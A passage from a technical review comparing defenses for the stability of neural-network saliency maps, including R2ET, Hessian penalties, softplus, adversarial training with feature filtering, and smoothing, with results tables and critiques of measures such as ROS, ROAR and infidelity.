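| Plain | 87.6 | 83.0 | 84.2 | 59.0 | 66.5 | 45.5 | 69.4 |
| Weight decay | 91.7 | 82.4 | 87.7 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 47.6 | 69.4 |
| Softplus | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 42.5 | 68.7 |
| Estimated Hessian | 87.1 | 78.4 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 75.0 |
| Exact Hessian | 89.6 | 81.9 | 77.2 | – | – | – | – |
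| SSR | 91.2 | 76.3 | 82.1 | – | – | – | – |
| Adversarial | 68.4 | 80.0 | 84.2 | 56.0 | 61.6 | 59.4 | 72.0 |
| R2ET, gaps only | 97.5 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 82.8 | 67.3 | 60.7 | 70.9 |
| R2ET, gaps only, closest pairs | 93.5 | 95.8 | 95.3 | 81.6 | 77.7 | 64.2 | 72.4 |
| R2ET, gaps and Hessian | 92.1 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 71.5 |
| R2ET, gaps and Hessian, closest pairs | 87.8 | 75.1 | 82.1 | 85.3 | 78.0 | 58.8 | 73.8 |

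Small differences mean little, because the paper repeats some of these settings in another table with figures that differ by up to 2.4 points. The overlap expected from a random ranking also depends on the dataset, and for the 16 COMPAS inputs it averages 50%.

Softplus was the best curvature defense for the tabular datasets, where it raised the overlap by 10 to 15 points, but it had little effect elsewhere. The estimated Hessian penalty raised the overlap by 26 points on MNIST, 11 on CIFAR-10, 13 on ADHD and 6 on BP, but slightly lowered it on the tabular datasets. Weight decay never changed the overlap by more than about four points.

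The team considered the exact Hessian and SSR practical only for the tabular datasets, although SSR's closed formula is also fast enough for CIFAR-10. The exact Hessian beat the estimate on two of the three tabular datasets.

The choice of k can change whether a defense appears to help. When only the top two features count (k = 2), all five curvature defenses beat plain training on Adult (100% against 79%) and on COMPAS (80% to 100% against 66%). On Bank, the plain network already keeps 98%, and the Hessian penalties and SSR do worse.

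Applying SmoothGrad with 50 samples to the plain networks raised the overlap by 6 to 9 points on the tabular datasets and MNIST but lowered it by 7 points on ADHD and 10 on BP.

### Why the Hessian penalties may have failed on the tables

*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* attributes the poor results of the Hessian penalties to the missing gap term. The activations could also explain them. Except for the softplus version, the networks in the tables use leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs but still has a kink at zero. The only smooth curvature in these networks comes from the output sigmoid, which can't reorder the map within a linear region, so all ranking changes happen at the kinks. Neither the exact Hessian nor SSR includes those kinks.

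The other four datasets, where the Hessian penalty helped, fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, the defended networks all used softplus. On MNIST and the brain networks, the output is a similarity between two representations, so the map can change direction even within a linear region. The explanation also fits the results on Adult and Bank, where the gap term alone did better than the gap and Hessian terms together. It remains a conjecture, and the penalties can still act indirectly, as the results for the top two features suggest. Training the table networks with both softplus and a Hessian penalty would test the conjecture.

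The "estimated Hessian" also differs from the penalty of Dombrowski and colleagues because it uses CURE's single direction per input instead of their random vectors.

### Accuracy

The paper measures accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a network scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). For each defense, the team kept only networks whose AUC on validation data was at most 0.02 below the plain network's, then chose the one with the highest top-k overlap. This makes the overlaps comparable, but it hides how much accuracy a stronger penalty would cost. The paper gives test figures for each defense only for the brain networks:

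| Training | AUC on ADHD | AUC on BP |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.766 | 0.681 |
| Weight decay | 0.751 | 0.674 |
| Softplus | 0.744 | 0.677 |
| Estimated Hessian | 0.762 | 0.658 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.641 |
| R2ET, gaps only | 0.709 | 0.670 |
| R2ET, gaps only, closest pairs | 0.710 | 0.671 |
| R2ET, gaps and Hessian | 0.717 | 0.683 |
| R2ET, gaps and Hessian, closest pairs | 0.759 | 0.689 |

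The Hessian penalty lowered AUC by 0.02 on BP, where it had the highest overlap of any method, and by almost nothing on ADHD. R2ET reached 71.6% overlap on ADHD, its largest lead over the curvature defenses, but its AUC fell by 0.05. The paper qualifies the Hessian penalty's result on BP because of its lower AUC, but describes R2ET on ADHD as both accurate and robust.

### How much the measure favors R2ET

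R2ET's training term contains the same sum of gaps that the ranking attack lowers, and the evaluation counts the resulting swaps. None of the curvature defenses targets that sum. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* also reports the better of two versions of the gap term and includes four variants of R2ET, so R2ET had more chances to produce a high score.

The best R2ET variant leads the best curvature defense by only 0.1 points on Adult, 0.5 on MNIST and 0.9 on CIFAR-10, all well below the differences between the paper's own tables. Softplus does best on COMPAS, and the Hessian penalty does best on BP. R2ET has a clear advantage only on Bank and ADHD. The perfect score on Bank needs checking, because the plain network's AUC there is just 0.64, and a nearly linear network would give almost every customer the same map.

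R2ET's results are similar under the distance attack, which doesn't target the gaps, so the method isn't merely fitted to one attack. On ADHD, its overlap is 91%, against 84% for the Hessian penalty. But the paper compares the defenses only by top-k overlap, so we can't tell from it whether R2ET also keeps the map's values stable.

The paper's evidence for thickness is partly circular. On COMPAS, the number of attack steps before the first swap correlated much more strongly with thickness than with the Hessian norm, and *Robust Ranking Explanations* (2023), another version of the work, calls thickness a strong indicator of stability. But the team measured thickness on attacked inputs, so thickness already reflects how well the ranking withstands an attack, whereas the Hessian norm describes only the original input.

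### A second comparison, by the angle between maps

Mehrpanah and colleagues also tested other defenses against the attack from the section on retraining, which turns the normalized map as far as possible. On ResNet-50, a penalty on the length of the input gradient scored 0.11, about the same as the smoother activation's 0.10, and had the highest accuracy, 84%. Adversarial training scored 0.21. Sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights whose neighbors also have a low loss, scored 0.30. On the vision transformer, these three defenses scored between 0.08 and 0.10, close to the undefended network's 0.11.

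A smoother activation was among the best defenses for images in this study, but softplus barely helped on CIFAR-10 in the ranking comparison. The different measures may explain part of the disagreement, and the learning rate may explain more. Mehrpanah and colleagues list it among the settings tuned for every defense but not for the ordinary network, and raising the learning rate alone gave a score of 0.10.

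The attack may also be too weak against the ReLU networks. It differentiates the gradient of the log-probability without replacing ReLU, so the search direction reflects the curvature of the softmax but not the kinks in ReLU. The low scores of the gradient penalty and the high learning rate are therefore less certain than the score of the smoother activation, where the attacker could follow the full curvature.

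## Adversarial training combined with smoothing inside the network

The experiments so far have used adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to cause errors, as a baseline for other defenses. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) use it as the defense and add a smoothing filter inside the network to fix a weakness they found in adversarial training.

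### A curvature bound for one unit

Bhusal and colleagues first link the stability of a map to how smoothly the gradient varies nearby. They do this for a network with a single unit, f(x) = q(w·x), where q is a smooth function. The saliency map is q′(w·x) w, so

‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ max|q″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

This is the path-length inequality for one unit. For Integrated Gradients with baseline u, the map is the entry-by-entry product of x − u and w, multiplied by the average slope of q on the line from u to x. A change in the input alters both factors, which gives a bound with two terms:

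(max|q′| · ‖w‖ + ½ max|q″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x − u‖) · ‖x′ − x‖

The first term remains even if q is a straight line, because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the input. The factor ½ appears because the points on the integration path move, on average, half as far as x does.

As in the single-unit model of Ghorbani and colleagues, a change in the input can rescale the gradient map but not rearrange it. The bound also doesn't explain why adversarial training would lower the curvature. The evidence that it does comes from experiments such as those of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

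### Input-side and output-side stability

Input-side stability is how little the map changes when the input changes. Bhusal and colleagues add Gaussian noise to an image, keep the noisy version only if the prediction stays the same, and compute the structural similarity (SSIM) between the saliency maps of the original and noisy images.

Output-side stability relates the change in the map to the change in the class scores. The measure, relative output stability (ROS), comes from Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. They argue that a network may process two similar inputs in different ways, and that the map should then change too. With h for the map and s for the list of class scores,

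ROS(x) = max over x′ of ‖(h(x) − h(x′)) / h(x)‖ / max(‖s(x) − s(x′)‖, ε_min)

The division by h(x) is entry by entry, x′ is any nearby input with the same predicted class, and the small constant ε_min prevents division by zero. Despite the name, a higher ROS means a less stable map.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the maximum from 50 random perturbations of each input. Both measures therefore test only random noise, and the study includes no attack on the saliency maps. An optimizer could make ROS much higher by changing the map while keeping the scores constant, as the 2019 attack by Dombrowski and colleagues does.

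### A filter on the feature maps

A convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids called feature maps, each showing where in the image the layer detected a particular pattern. The added block replaces every value in each feature map with a weighted average of the 3 × 3 window around it. Bhusal and colleagues place the block after the first convolutional or residual block and keep it there during both training and prediction.

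Xie, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* to protect predictions. They had noticed that a barely visible attack on an image produces conspicuous noise in the feature maps of later layers. Their denoising block filters the feature maps, mixes the channels at each position with a 1 × 1 convolution, and adds the result to the unfiltered input. Removing the 1 × 1 convolution lowered accuracy under a 100-step attack from 45.5% to 36.8%, and the network failed to train without the unfiltered input added back.

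The filter needs only one forward and one backward pass per map, while SmoothGrad needs many. The map is also the exact gradient of the network that makes the prediction, whereas SmoothGrad explains a smoothed version of the network. However, retraining means that the network making the prediction is a new one.

Smoothing the finished map would leave the network unchanged, but it would mix each pixel's score with its neighbors', so the result would no longer be the network's gradient. In *Structured Gradient based Interpretations via Norm Regularized Adversarial Training*, Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) similarly object that making a finished map sparse often makes it much less faithful to the original gradient map, so they change the training instead.

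A Gaussian filter can make the network less sensitive to fine detail by weakening that detail before it reaches the later layers. An even 3 × 3 average, for example, leaves a uniform area unchanged but shrinks a one-pixel checkerboard pattern to a ninth of its strength. The filter is linear, so it has no curvature of its own and can't round off a kink as softplus does. Weakening fine detail doesn't guarantee low curvature either, because the later layers can learn larger weights to compensate, and in a block like that of Xie and colleagues the unfiltered pattern also gets through.

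### Sparser maps with a worse ROS

The main experiments use three image datasets with ten classes each. The team trained a network with two convolutional layers on Fashion-MNIST (small grayscale pictures of clothing), a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 on Imagenette.

Sparsity is measured by the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 when a single pixel holds the entire score. In this table, "filtered" means adversarial training with the Gaussian filter:

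| Images | Map | Gini: natural | Gini: adversarial | Gini: filtered | ROS: natural | ROS: adversarial | ROS: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Gradient | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Integrated Gradients | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.16 |
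| Imagenette | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Imagenette | Integrated Gradients | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.59 |

Adversarial training makes the maps sparser in every row, though only slightly on Imagenette, where the training was much milder. The attacker there could change each pixel value by up to 1/255, compared with 0.1 (about 25/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1) on the other two datasets.

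The maps of naturally trained networks quickly lose structural similarity as input noise increases. Adversarial training consistently slows this loss, and the filter slows it further. The filter helps most at moderate to strong noise and on Imagenette.

On the output side, adversarial training raises ROS in all six rows. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the maps of adversarially trained networks can change noticeably even when the prediction stays the same and the class scores barely change. Adding the filter then lowers ROS in every row, though by only 0.01 in two of them, and only Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 ends up with a lower ROS than on the natural network. The team reports the same general pattern for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with smaller gains in sparsity.

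### How ROS can rise while the map becomes steadier

The output-side weakness may come partly from how ROS is defined. ROS divides the change in the map by the change in the class scores, and adversarial training trains a network to keep those scores steady. Suppose a perturbation changes one network's map by 50% and its scores by 1, and changes another network's map by 20% and its scores by 0.2. The second network has twice the ROS (1.0 against 0.5), although its map changed less than half as much. This would explain how ROS can be higher even though structural similarity is better.

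Sparsity can raise ROS too, because the formula divides each pixel's change by that pixel's own score. If two pixels have scores of 0.5 and 0.5 and each changes by 0.05, the numerator is 0.14. With scores of 0.95 and 0.05, the same changes give 1.0, almost all from the pixel with the lower score. A viewer who looks at the bright parts of the map wouldn't notice this difference.

Like the Hessian norm, ROS depends on the scale of the class scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes ROS ten times smaller, as long as the score change stays above ε_min. So ROS is better suited to comparing explanation methods on one network, as Agarwal and colleagues did, than to comparing networks trained in different ways.

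The direct map attack of Mehrpanah and colleagues tests the claim better because it penalizes changes in the output instead of dividing by them. Under this attack, adversarial training made the ResNet-50 maps turn less, but the scores vary widely (0.21 ± 0.3 against 0.61 ± 0.5) and the attack may be weak on ReLU networks. Running it on the filtered networks would show whether the filter adds any protection.

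### Whether the Gaussian filter matters

Bhusal and colleagues also tried mean and median filters in place of the Gaussian one, and concluded that local smoothing in general makes the maps more stable. The evidence for ROS is mixed:

| Images | Map | No filter | Gaussian | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Gradient | 13.12 | 11.77 | 12.16 | 10.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Integrated Gradients | 9.19 | 8.56 | 10.18 | 11.94 |
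| CIFAR-10 | Gradient | 2.55 | 2.54 | 2.59 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 4.48 | 4.16 | 4.60 | 4.13 |
| Imagenette | Gradient | 2.88 | 2.77 | 2.52 | 2.55 |
| Imagenette | Integrated Gradients | 5.60 | 5.59 | 5.03 | 5.08 |

The mean filter makes ROS worse in three of the six rows, and the median filter gives both the best and the worst result on Fashion-MNIST.

The Gaussian and mean filters should behave almost identically if the code follows the formula in the supplement. The formula computes the Gaussian's standard deviation from the size of the input image, not the 3 × 3 window. For a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, the standard deviation is 5.15, so the weights in the window range only from 0.110 in the corners to 0.114 in the center. In a mean filter, every weight is 0.111. The gap between the two columns, which is 1.62 in one row, would then be mostly chance variation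 between training runs. Most of the improvements from the Gaussian filter are smaller than 1.62.

The position of the filter also matters little. On CIFAR-10, ROS for the gradient map was higher than the natural network's by 0.21 with the filter after the first residual block, 0.23 after the second and 0.24 after the third. With adversarial training and no filter, the difference was 0.22, so the later positions gave no improvement.

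Xie and colleagues used a "null" block, with the 1 × 1 convolution but no filter, as a control. Every filter gave higher accuracy than the null block under attacks that used the network's internals. But under attacks prepared without access to the network, local filters such as the mean and median were not convincingly better (43.6% to 44.4%, against 44.1% for the null block). A similar control for saliency maps would separate the effect of smoothing from that of the extra layer.

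### Fidelity scores

To test fidelity, Bhusal and colleagues used ROAD, which removes the highest-scored pixels first and fills the gaps with noisy values interpolated from their surroundings. This keeps the altered images closer to real photographs than blacking the pixels out would. The score averages the drop in the network's output over the removal steps, and a higher value is better:

| Images | Map | Natural | Adversarial | Filtered |
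|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Gradient | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Integrated Gradients | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Imagenette | Gradient | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Imagenette | Integrated Gradients | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The filter improves the gradient maps slightly, with the largest gain on Imagenette, but it never improves Integrated Gradients. There is no sign of a large loss of fidelity.

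However, each column is for a different network, and a network that is more sensitive to missing pixels gets a higher score even if its map is no better. Removing pixels from each network's inputs in random order would show how much of the difference in scores comes from the network.

### The user study

Bhusal and colleagues showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. The images came from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and each participant rated 60 pairs of image and map without knowing which network had produced the map. The ratings ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

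| Statement | Natural | Adversarial | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation gives enough information to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Based on the explanation, I trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

Most of the gain comes from adversarial training, and the filter adds only 0.06 to trust. When participants compared the three maps, 58% chose the filtered network's map as the most comprehensible, 27% chose the unfiltered adversarially trained network's, and 15% chose the natural network's. Some described the unfiltered adversarial maps as sharp but incomplete because they missed structure around the object. A higher Gini index therefore does not always help a viewer.

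The team reports p-values as small as about 10⁻⁷², for the comparison of all three networks. That figure is consistent with treating about 280 ratings per network as independent, but only 65 people took part, and ratings by the same person are not independent. The preference for the adversarially trained networks is large enough that it would probably remain significant in an analysis that accounts for repeated ratings.

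Participants didn't see how a map changed under perturbation, so their ratings reflect how the maps look, not how stable they are. On CIFAR-10, the filtered and unfiltered networks have practically the same ROS for gradient maps anyway. The ratings also can't show whether participants' trust in the maps was justified. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) warns that a very stable map may still point to a misleading region, so it adds a training objective that aligns the explanation with the right features.

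### Accuracy and computing time

How much accuracy a network loses in adversarial training depends on how strong the training attacks are. Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 for ImageNet against changes of up to 16 out of 256 per pixel value, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 78.9% to 62.3%. Adding their filtering blocks raised it to 65.3%. In ordinary training, the blocks changed accuracy by no more than 0.2 points. Mehrpanah and colleagues found no loss on Imagenette, where the adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached 78% and the ordinary one 77%. Bhusal and colleagues used a limit of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, which is higher than that of Xie and colleagues, so a considerable loss is likely there.

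Training is also slow, because the algorithm has to attack every image before the network can learn from it. Bhusal and colleagues used 40 attack steps per image on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 20 on Imagenette, so training took roughly 40 and 20 times as much computation as usual. Xie and colleagues used 30 steps and needed 52 hours on 128 graphics cards to train their ResNet-152 without the filter. The filter adds little computation.

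## What smoothing removes from the explanation

β-smoothing and SmoothGrad remove fine detail from the saliency map but leave it in the network. If the network's decisions really depend on sharp jumps at the level of single pixels, a smooth map hides that fact from the user. If the jumps don't affect its behavior over the distances the user cares about, smoothing only removes noise. There is experimental evidence for both views, partly because researchers measure fidelity in different ways.

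### A narrow spike

The difference is easiest to see in a function of one input:

g(x) = x + 5·relu(x + 0.01) − 10·relu(x) + 5·relu(x − 0.01)

For example, the score of a model with one input x could be a straight line of slope 1 with a triangular spike at zero, 0.05 high and 0.02 wide. At x = 0.001, on the falling side of the spike, the score is 0.046 and the gradient is −4. Averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 gives +1.00 at the same point, because most noisy copies miss the spike and the slopes of its two sides nearly cancel in the average.

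The plain gradient correctly describes the effect of a tiny change, since moving x from 0.001 to 0.002 lowers the score to 0.042. The average gradient describes the trend over a distance of about 0.1. Between x = −0.099 and x = 0.101, the score rises by exactly as much as x does.

Which slope matters depends on how the network uses the score. If it accepts inputs that score above 0.04, it accepts 0.001 only because of the spike, and it rejects 0.003, which scores 0.038. The user can't tell this from a slope of +1. If the threshold is 0.5 instead, the spike changes no decision, and the slope of −4 only distracts the user.

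### High frequencies in ReLU networks

Mehrpanah and colleagues (2025) analyze this kind of detail by frequency. A Fourier transform writes a function as a sum of waves, and its power spectrum gives the strength of the wave at each frequency ω. Differentiating a wave multiplies its amplitude by ω, so a gradient amplifies fine ripples. A ripple with an amplitude of 0.001 and a frequency of 5,000 hardly changes the score but changes the gradient by up to 5.

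ReLU produces many such ripples. Its second derivative is a Dirac delta, which contains all frequencies equally, so the amplitudes in ReLU itself fall only as 1/ω². For softplus, the amplitudes are also multiplied by (πω/β)/sinh(πω/β), which is 0.27 at ω = β and 0.0015 at ω = 3β.

These frequencies describe how the score varies with the pixel values, whereas a saliency map's grain depends on its spatial frequencies, which describe how quickly the map varies across the image. Mehrpanah and colleagues link the two with a theorem. It states that when neighboring pixels tend to be similar, as they do in images, a network with more high-frequency content also has a map with more high spatial frequencies. On this view, the grain reflects a property of the network and isn't an error in the gradient.

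The proof replaces the network with a kernel model, a weighted sum of similarity functions centered on the training images, and then reduces the training set to a single image. The proof makes the link plausible but doesn't guarantee it for a real network.

The experiments measure graininess by expected frequency (EF). The team replaces each pixel's score with its rank, computes the map's spatial power spectrum, averages it over all directions and normalizes it. With S(ω) for the result,

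EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

EF is low for maps with broad bright areas and high for speckled ones. The team trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two resolutions of Imagenette, with ten random starts for each dataset, and varied only the smoothness of the activation. On average, EF rose on every dataset as β increased toward the ReLU limit.

Batch normalization considerably increased the high-frequency content, and skip connections increased it slightly. Changing the depth or adding Gaussian noise to the training images made little difference. The learning rate changed the shape of the spectrum but not its high-frequency end.

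### The explanation gap

Averaging over noise weakens each wave by a factor that depends on its frequency, which is e^(−σ²ω²/2) for Gaussian noise. With σ = 0.1, a wave that repeats every 1.0 in the input keeps 82% of its amplitude, while one that repeats every 0.1 practically vanishes. SmoothGrad therefore explains a surrogate network without the high-frequency waves, as the convolution identity also implies.

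Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap between a network f and its surrogate f̃ as

G(f, f̃) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

where the integral runs over the data. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, and any smoothing that changes the map increases the gap. In the spike example, the contribution at x = 0.001 is (−4 − 1)² = 25, whether or not the spike affects a decision. The definition therefore settles the dispute in advance in favor of the plain gradient. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) also measures fidelity to the plain gradient and finds that stronger smoothing lowers it. The same work shows a benefit of smoothing that the gap leaves out, because SmoothGrad maps depend less on the randomness of training.

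Mehrpanah and colleagues don't compute the gap directly, because they regard most surrogates as inaccessible. They use the change in expected frequency instead:

ΔEF = |EF of the plain gradient − EF of the explanation|

This indirect step is unnecessary for SmoothGrad because its map already estimates the surrogate's gradient, so one could subtract the map from the plain gradient pixel by pixel.

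ΔEF can also miss a large gap, because a power spectrum doesn't record where things are. A map that highlights the background next to a dog can have the same EF as one that highlights the dog. The paper counts this invariance to shifts as an advantage, but it means ΔEF measures how much graininess a method removes or adds, not whether the map highlights the right pixels.

### The measured change by method

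The first row of this table gives the EF of the plain gradient, and the other rows give ΔEF. All values are averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000. Grad-CAM combines the feature maps of a late layer into a coarse map and enlarges it to image size.

| | Small ReLU network, Imagenette | Same network trained with softplus, β = 0.9 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Vision transformer, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
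| Plain gradient (EF) | 0.390 | 0.202 | 0.263 | 0.222 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.025 | 0.130 | 0.041 |
| LRP | 0.005 | – | 0.019 | – |

SmoothGrad lowers the EF of the saliency map by 27% for the small ReLU network, but by only 6% for ResNet-50 and less than 1% for the transformer. The larger networks' maps may contain less for smoothing to remove. Sampling error is another possible reason, since averaging gradients over only a few noisy copies of the input leaves some noise in the map.

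The result for Integrated Gradients shows the weakness of ΔEF as a measure. An Integrated Gradients map can differ greatly from the plain gradient, yet its ΔEF on the small network is only 0.007.

The theory is also less reliable for transformers. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained two vision transformers on Imagenette, one with ReLU and one with the smoother GELU. The plain gradient had an EF of 0.239 with ReLU and 0.248 with GELU, whereas the theory predicts a lower EF for GELU. They conclude that the architecture matters more than the activation here.

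### Smoothing during training

Training the small network with softplus at β = 0.9 lowered the EF of its plain gradient from 0.390 to 0.202, while no explanation method brought the ReLU network's EF below 0.286. The softplus network's map still has a gap of zero because it is a plain gradient, and SmoothGrad hardly changes its graininess.

To compare networks of similar quality, the team stopped training each one when it reached a modest validation accuracy of 80% on Fashion-MNIST, 70% on CIFAR-10 or 60% on Imagenette. When they removed the limit on Imagenette and trained for about 200 passes through the training data, the smoother networks ended with lower validation accuracy than the ReLU network.

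Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute this to the smoother networks having difficulty learning high-frequency information. If they are right, the sharp detail helps a ReLU network classify images, and a saliency map without it omits something the network uses. But they also note that ReLU networks benefit from well-established methods for choosing starting weights, so part of the difference may come from easier training.

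### Infidelity at different scales

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, test a map by its predictions. Their infidelity score for a map Φ is

INFD(Φ) = E[(I·Φ − (g(x) − g(x − I)))²]

where I is a random change to the input. The score is low when the product of the map and the change correctly predicts the change in the network's output.

The best map depends on the size of the change I. Yeh and colleagues prove that for changes to single pixels, the best map approaches the plain gradient as the changes shrink to zero. For larger changes, it is a weighted average of Integrated Gradients maps, and they compare this average to SmoothGrad. When I is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the best map is exactly the expected SmoothGrad map for that σ, because integration by parts shows that, for each pixel of I, the average of I·(g(x)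 − g(x − I)) equals σ² times the average gradient.

In the spike example, which gradient has the lower infidelity depends on the scale. At x = 0.001 with σ = 0.1, the infidelity is about 0.25 for the plain gradient and 0.002 for the average gradient. With σ = 0.0001, it is practically zero for the plain gradient and 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the average gradient. Torop and colleagues' prediction test, in which softplus gradients did so well, is the same measure with changes spread over a ball. When the changes are large, this measure favors smooth maps. That is fair if the user is asking about large changes, but it doesn't show how well the map describes small ones.

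*Saliency strikes back* (2023) gives more evidence that some of the detail is noise. It treats the high spatial frequencies in gradient maps as artifacts and removes them with filters of different strengths. The error of the first-order approximation, which uses the gradient to predict nearby outputs, stayed very close to the baseline, so the high frequencies seem to contribute little to those predictions.

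### When smoothing lowers infidelity

Yeh and colleagues also give conditions under which averaging the maps of nearby inputs makes an explanation more faithful:

INFD(smoothed map) ≤ C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) × average INFD of the nearby maps

C₁ compares the variation in the network's response to I across nearby inputs with the error of the maps at those inputs. It is small when the maps vary much more than the network's responses do. C₂ is at most 1 and is small when the errors of the maps at nearby inputs have different signs and cancel.

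Smoothing is guaranteed to help, compared with the average map nearby, if C₂ is at most 1 − 2√C₁. For C₁ = 0.04, C₂ can be at most 0.6. The theorem allows C₁ to be as large as 1/√2, but the bound's denominator reaches zero at C₁ = 1/4, so the bound makes sense only below that value. Both constants are worst cases over all inputs, so they are hard to check for a deep network.

The experiments measured infidelity and max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map within a small radius of the input. Yeh and colleagues estimated max-sensitivity by random sampling, so it is a random-noise test. The last column of this table gives the infidelity of a map that they optimized for this score:

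| Images | Map | Sensitivity: plain | Sensitivity: SmoothGrad | Infidelity: plain | Infidelity: SmoothGrad | Infidelity: optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 | 0.51 |
| MNIST | Gradient×Input | 0.56 | 0.28 | 2.38 | 1.89 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient×Input | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 | 2.27 |
| ImageNet | Gradient×Input | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

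For the Gradient×Input maps, the perturbation I removes square patches of the image, which is a large change. SmoothGrad lowers infidelity by 13% on CIFAR-10 and 4% on ImageNet, while the optimized maps lower it by about 85% on both. Modest smoothing therefore does not worsen infidelity. In the paper's appendix, infidelity first falls and then rises as the smoothing radius grows.

A small user study suggests that SmoothGrad's improvement in infidelity may do little to help people interpret a network. Yeh and colleagues trained two networks on captioned pictures of birds and frogs. One network relied on the picture and the other on the caption, and 16 people were asked to tell from the maps which part each network used. SmoothGrad had lower infidelity than the plain gradient (0.38 against 0.55), but people were right 50% of the time with SmoothGrad and 47% with the plain gradient, no better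 than guessing. They were right 88% of the time with a map optimized for low infidelity.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the main drawback of pixel flipping by retraining the network on the altered images. Their test is called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
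2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels (from 10% to 90%) with the average color.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy. The lower it is, the more useful information the map has found.

Retraining raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.5% to 63.5% on ImageNet photographs in which a random 90% of the pixels had been replaced. Accuracy on intact images was 76.7%.

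Hooker and colleagues ran the test on ImageNet and two collections of food and bird photographs, training five networks for each setting. Removing the top pixels of a plain gradient map lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels did. SmoothGrad, with 15 noisy copies, did worse than both random removal and a single gradient. But SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the same noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random removal on all three collections.

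The three methods are closely related, since for each pixel

average of the squares = (average)² + variance

If a pixel's derivative is +5 in half the noisy copies and −5 in the other half, SmoothGrad gives it a score of 0, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad give it 25. VarGrad keeps only the fluctuations that SmoothGrad averages away, yet it ranks pixels better than chance. This is evidence that the fluctuations contain information about which pixels matter.

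But the maps also differ in shape. Hooker and colleagues observed that the two successful variants seem to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels scattered over the image. A retrained network can fill in scattered gaps from neighboring pixels, so ROAR can rate maps higher when their high-scoring pixels are clustered. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested this on CIFAR-10. Its method scored slightly below two methods with smoother maps. Blurring the finished map closed the gap, although blurring adds no knowledge about the network.

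The gaps may also give the retrained network new clues, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. If the gaps trace a bird's outline, for example, the network may recognize the bird from them. This could explain how a map can do worse than random.

The signs of the derivatives probably matter too. Squaring a single gradient, without averaging, improved its ROAR result from worse than random to slightly better than random. Squaring doesn't change the order of absolute values, so the unsquared ranking apparently put strongly negative derivatives last. SmoothGrad's poor result may therefore not apply to maps that show absolute values, as many do. ROAR also tests a newly trained network, so it measures whether the removed pixels contained information about the class, and only indirectly whether the original network used them.

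### Robustness at the cost of accuracy

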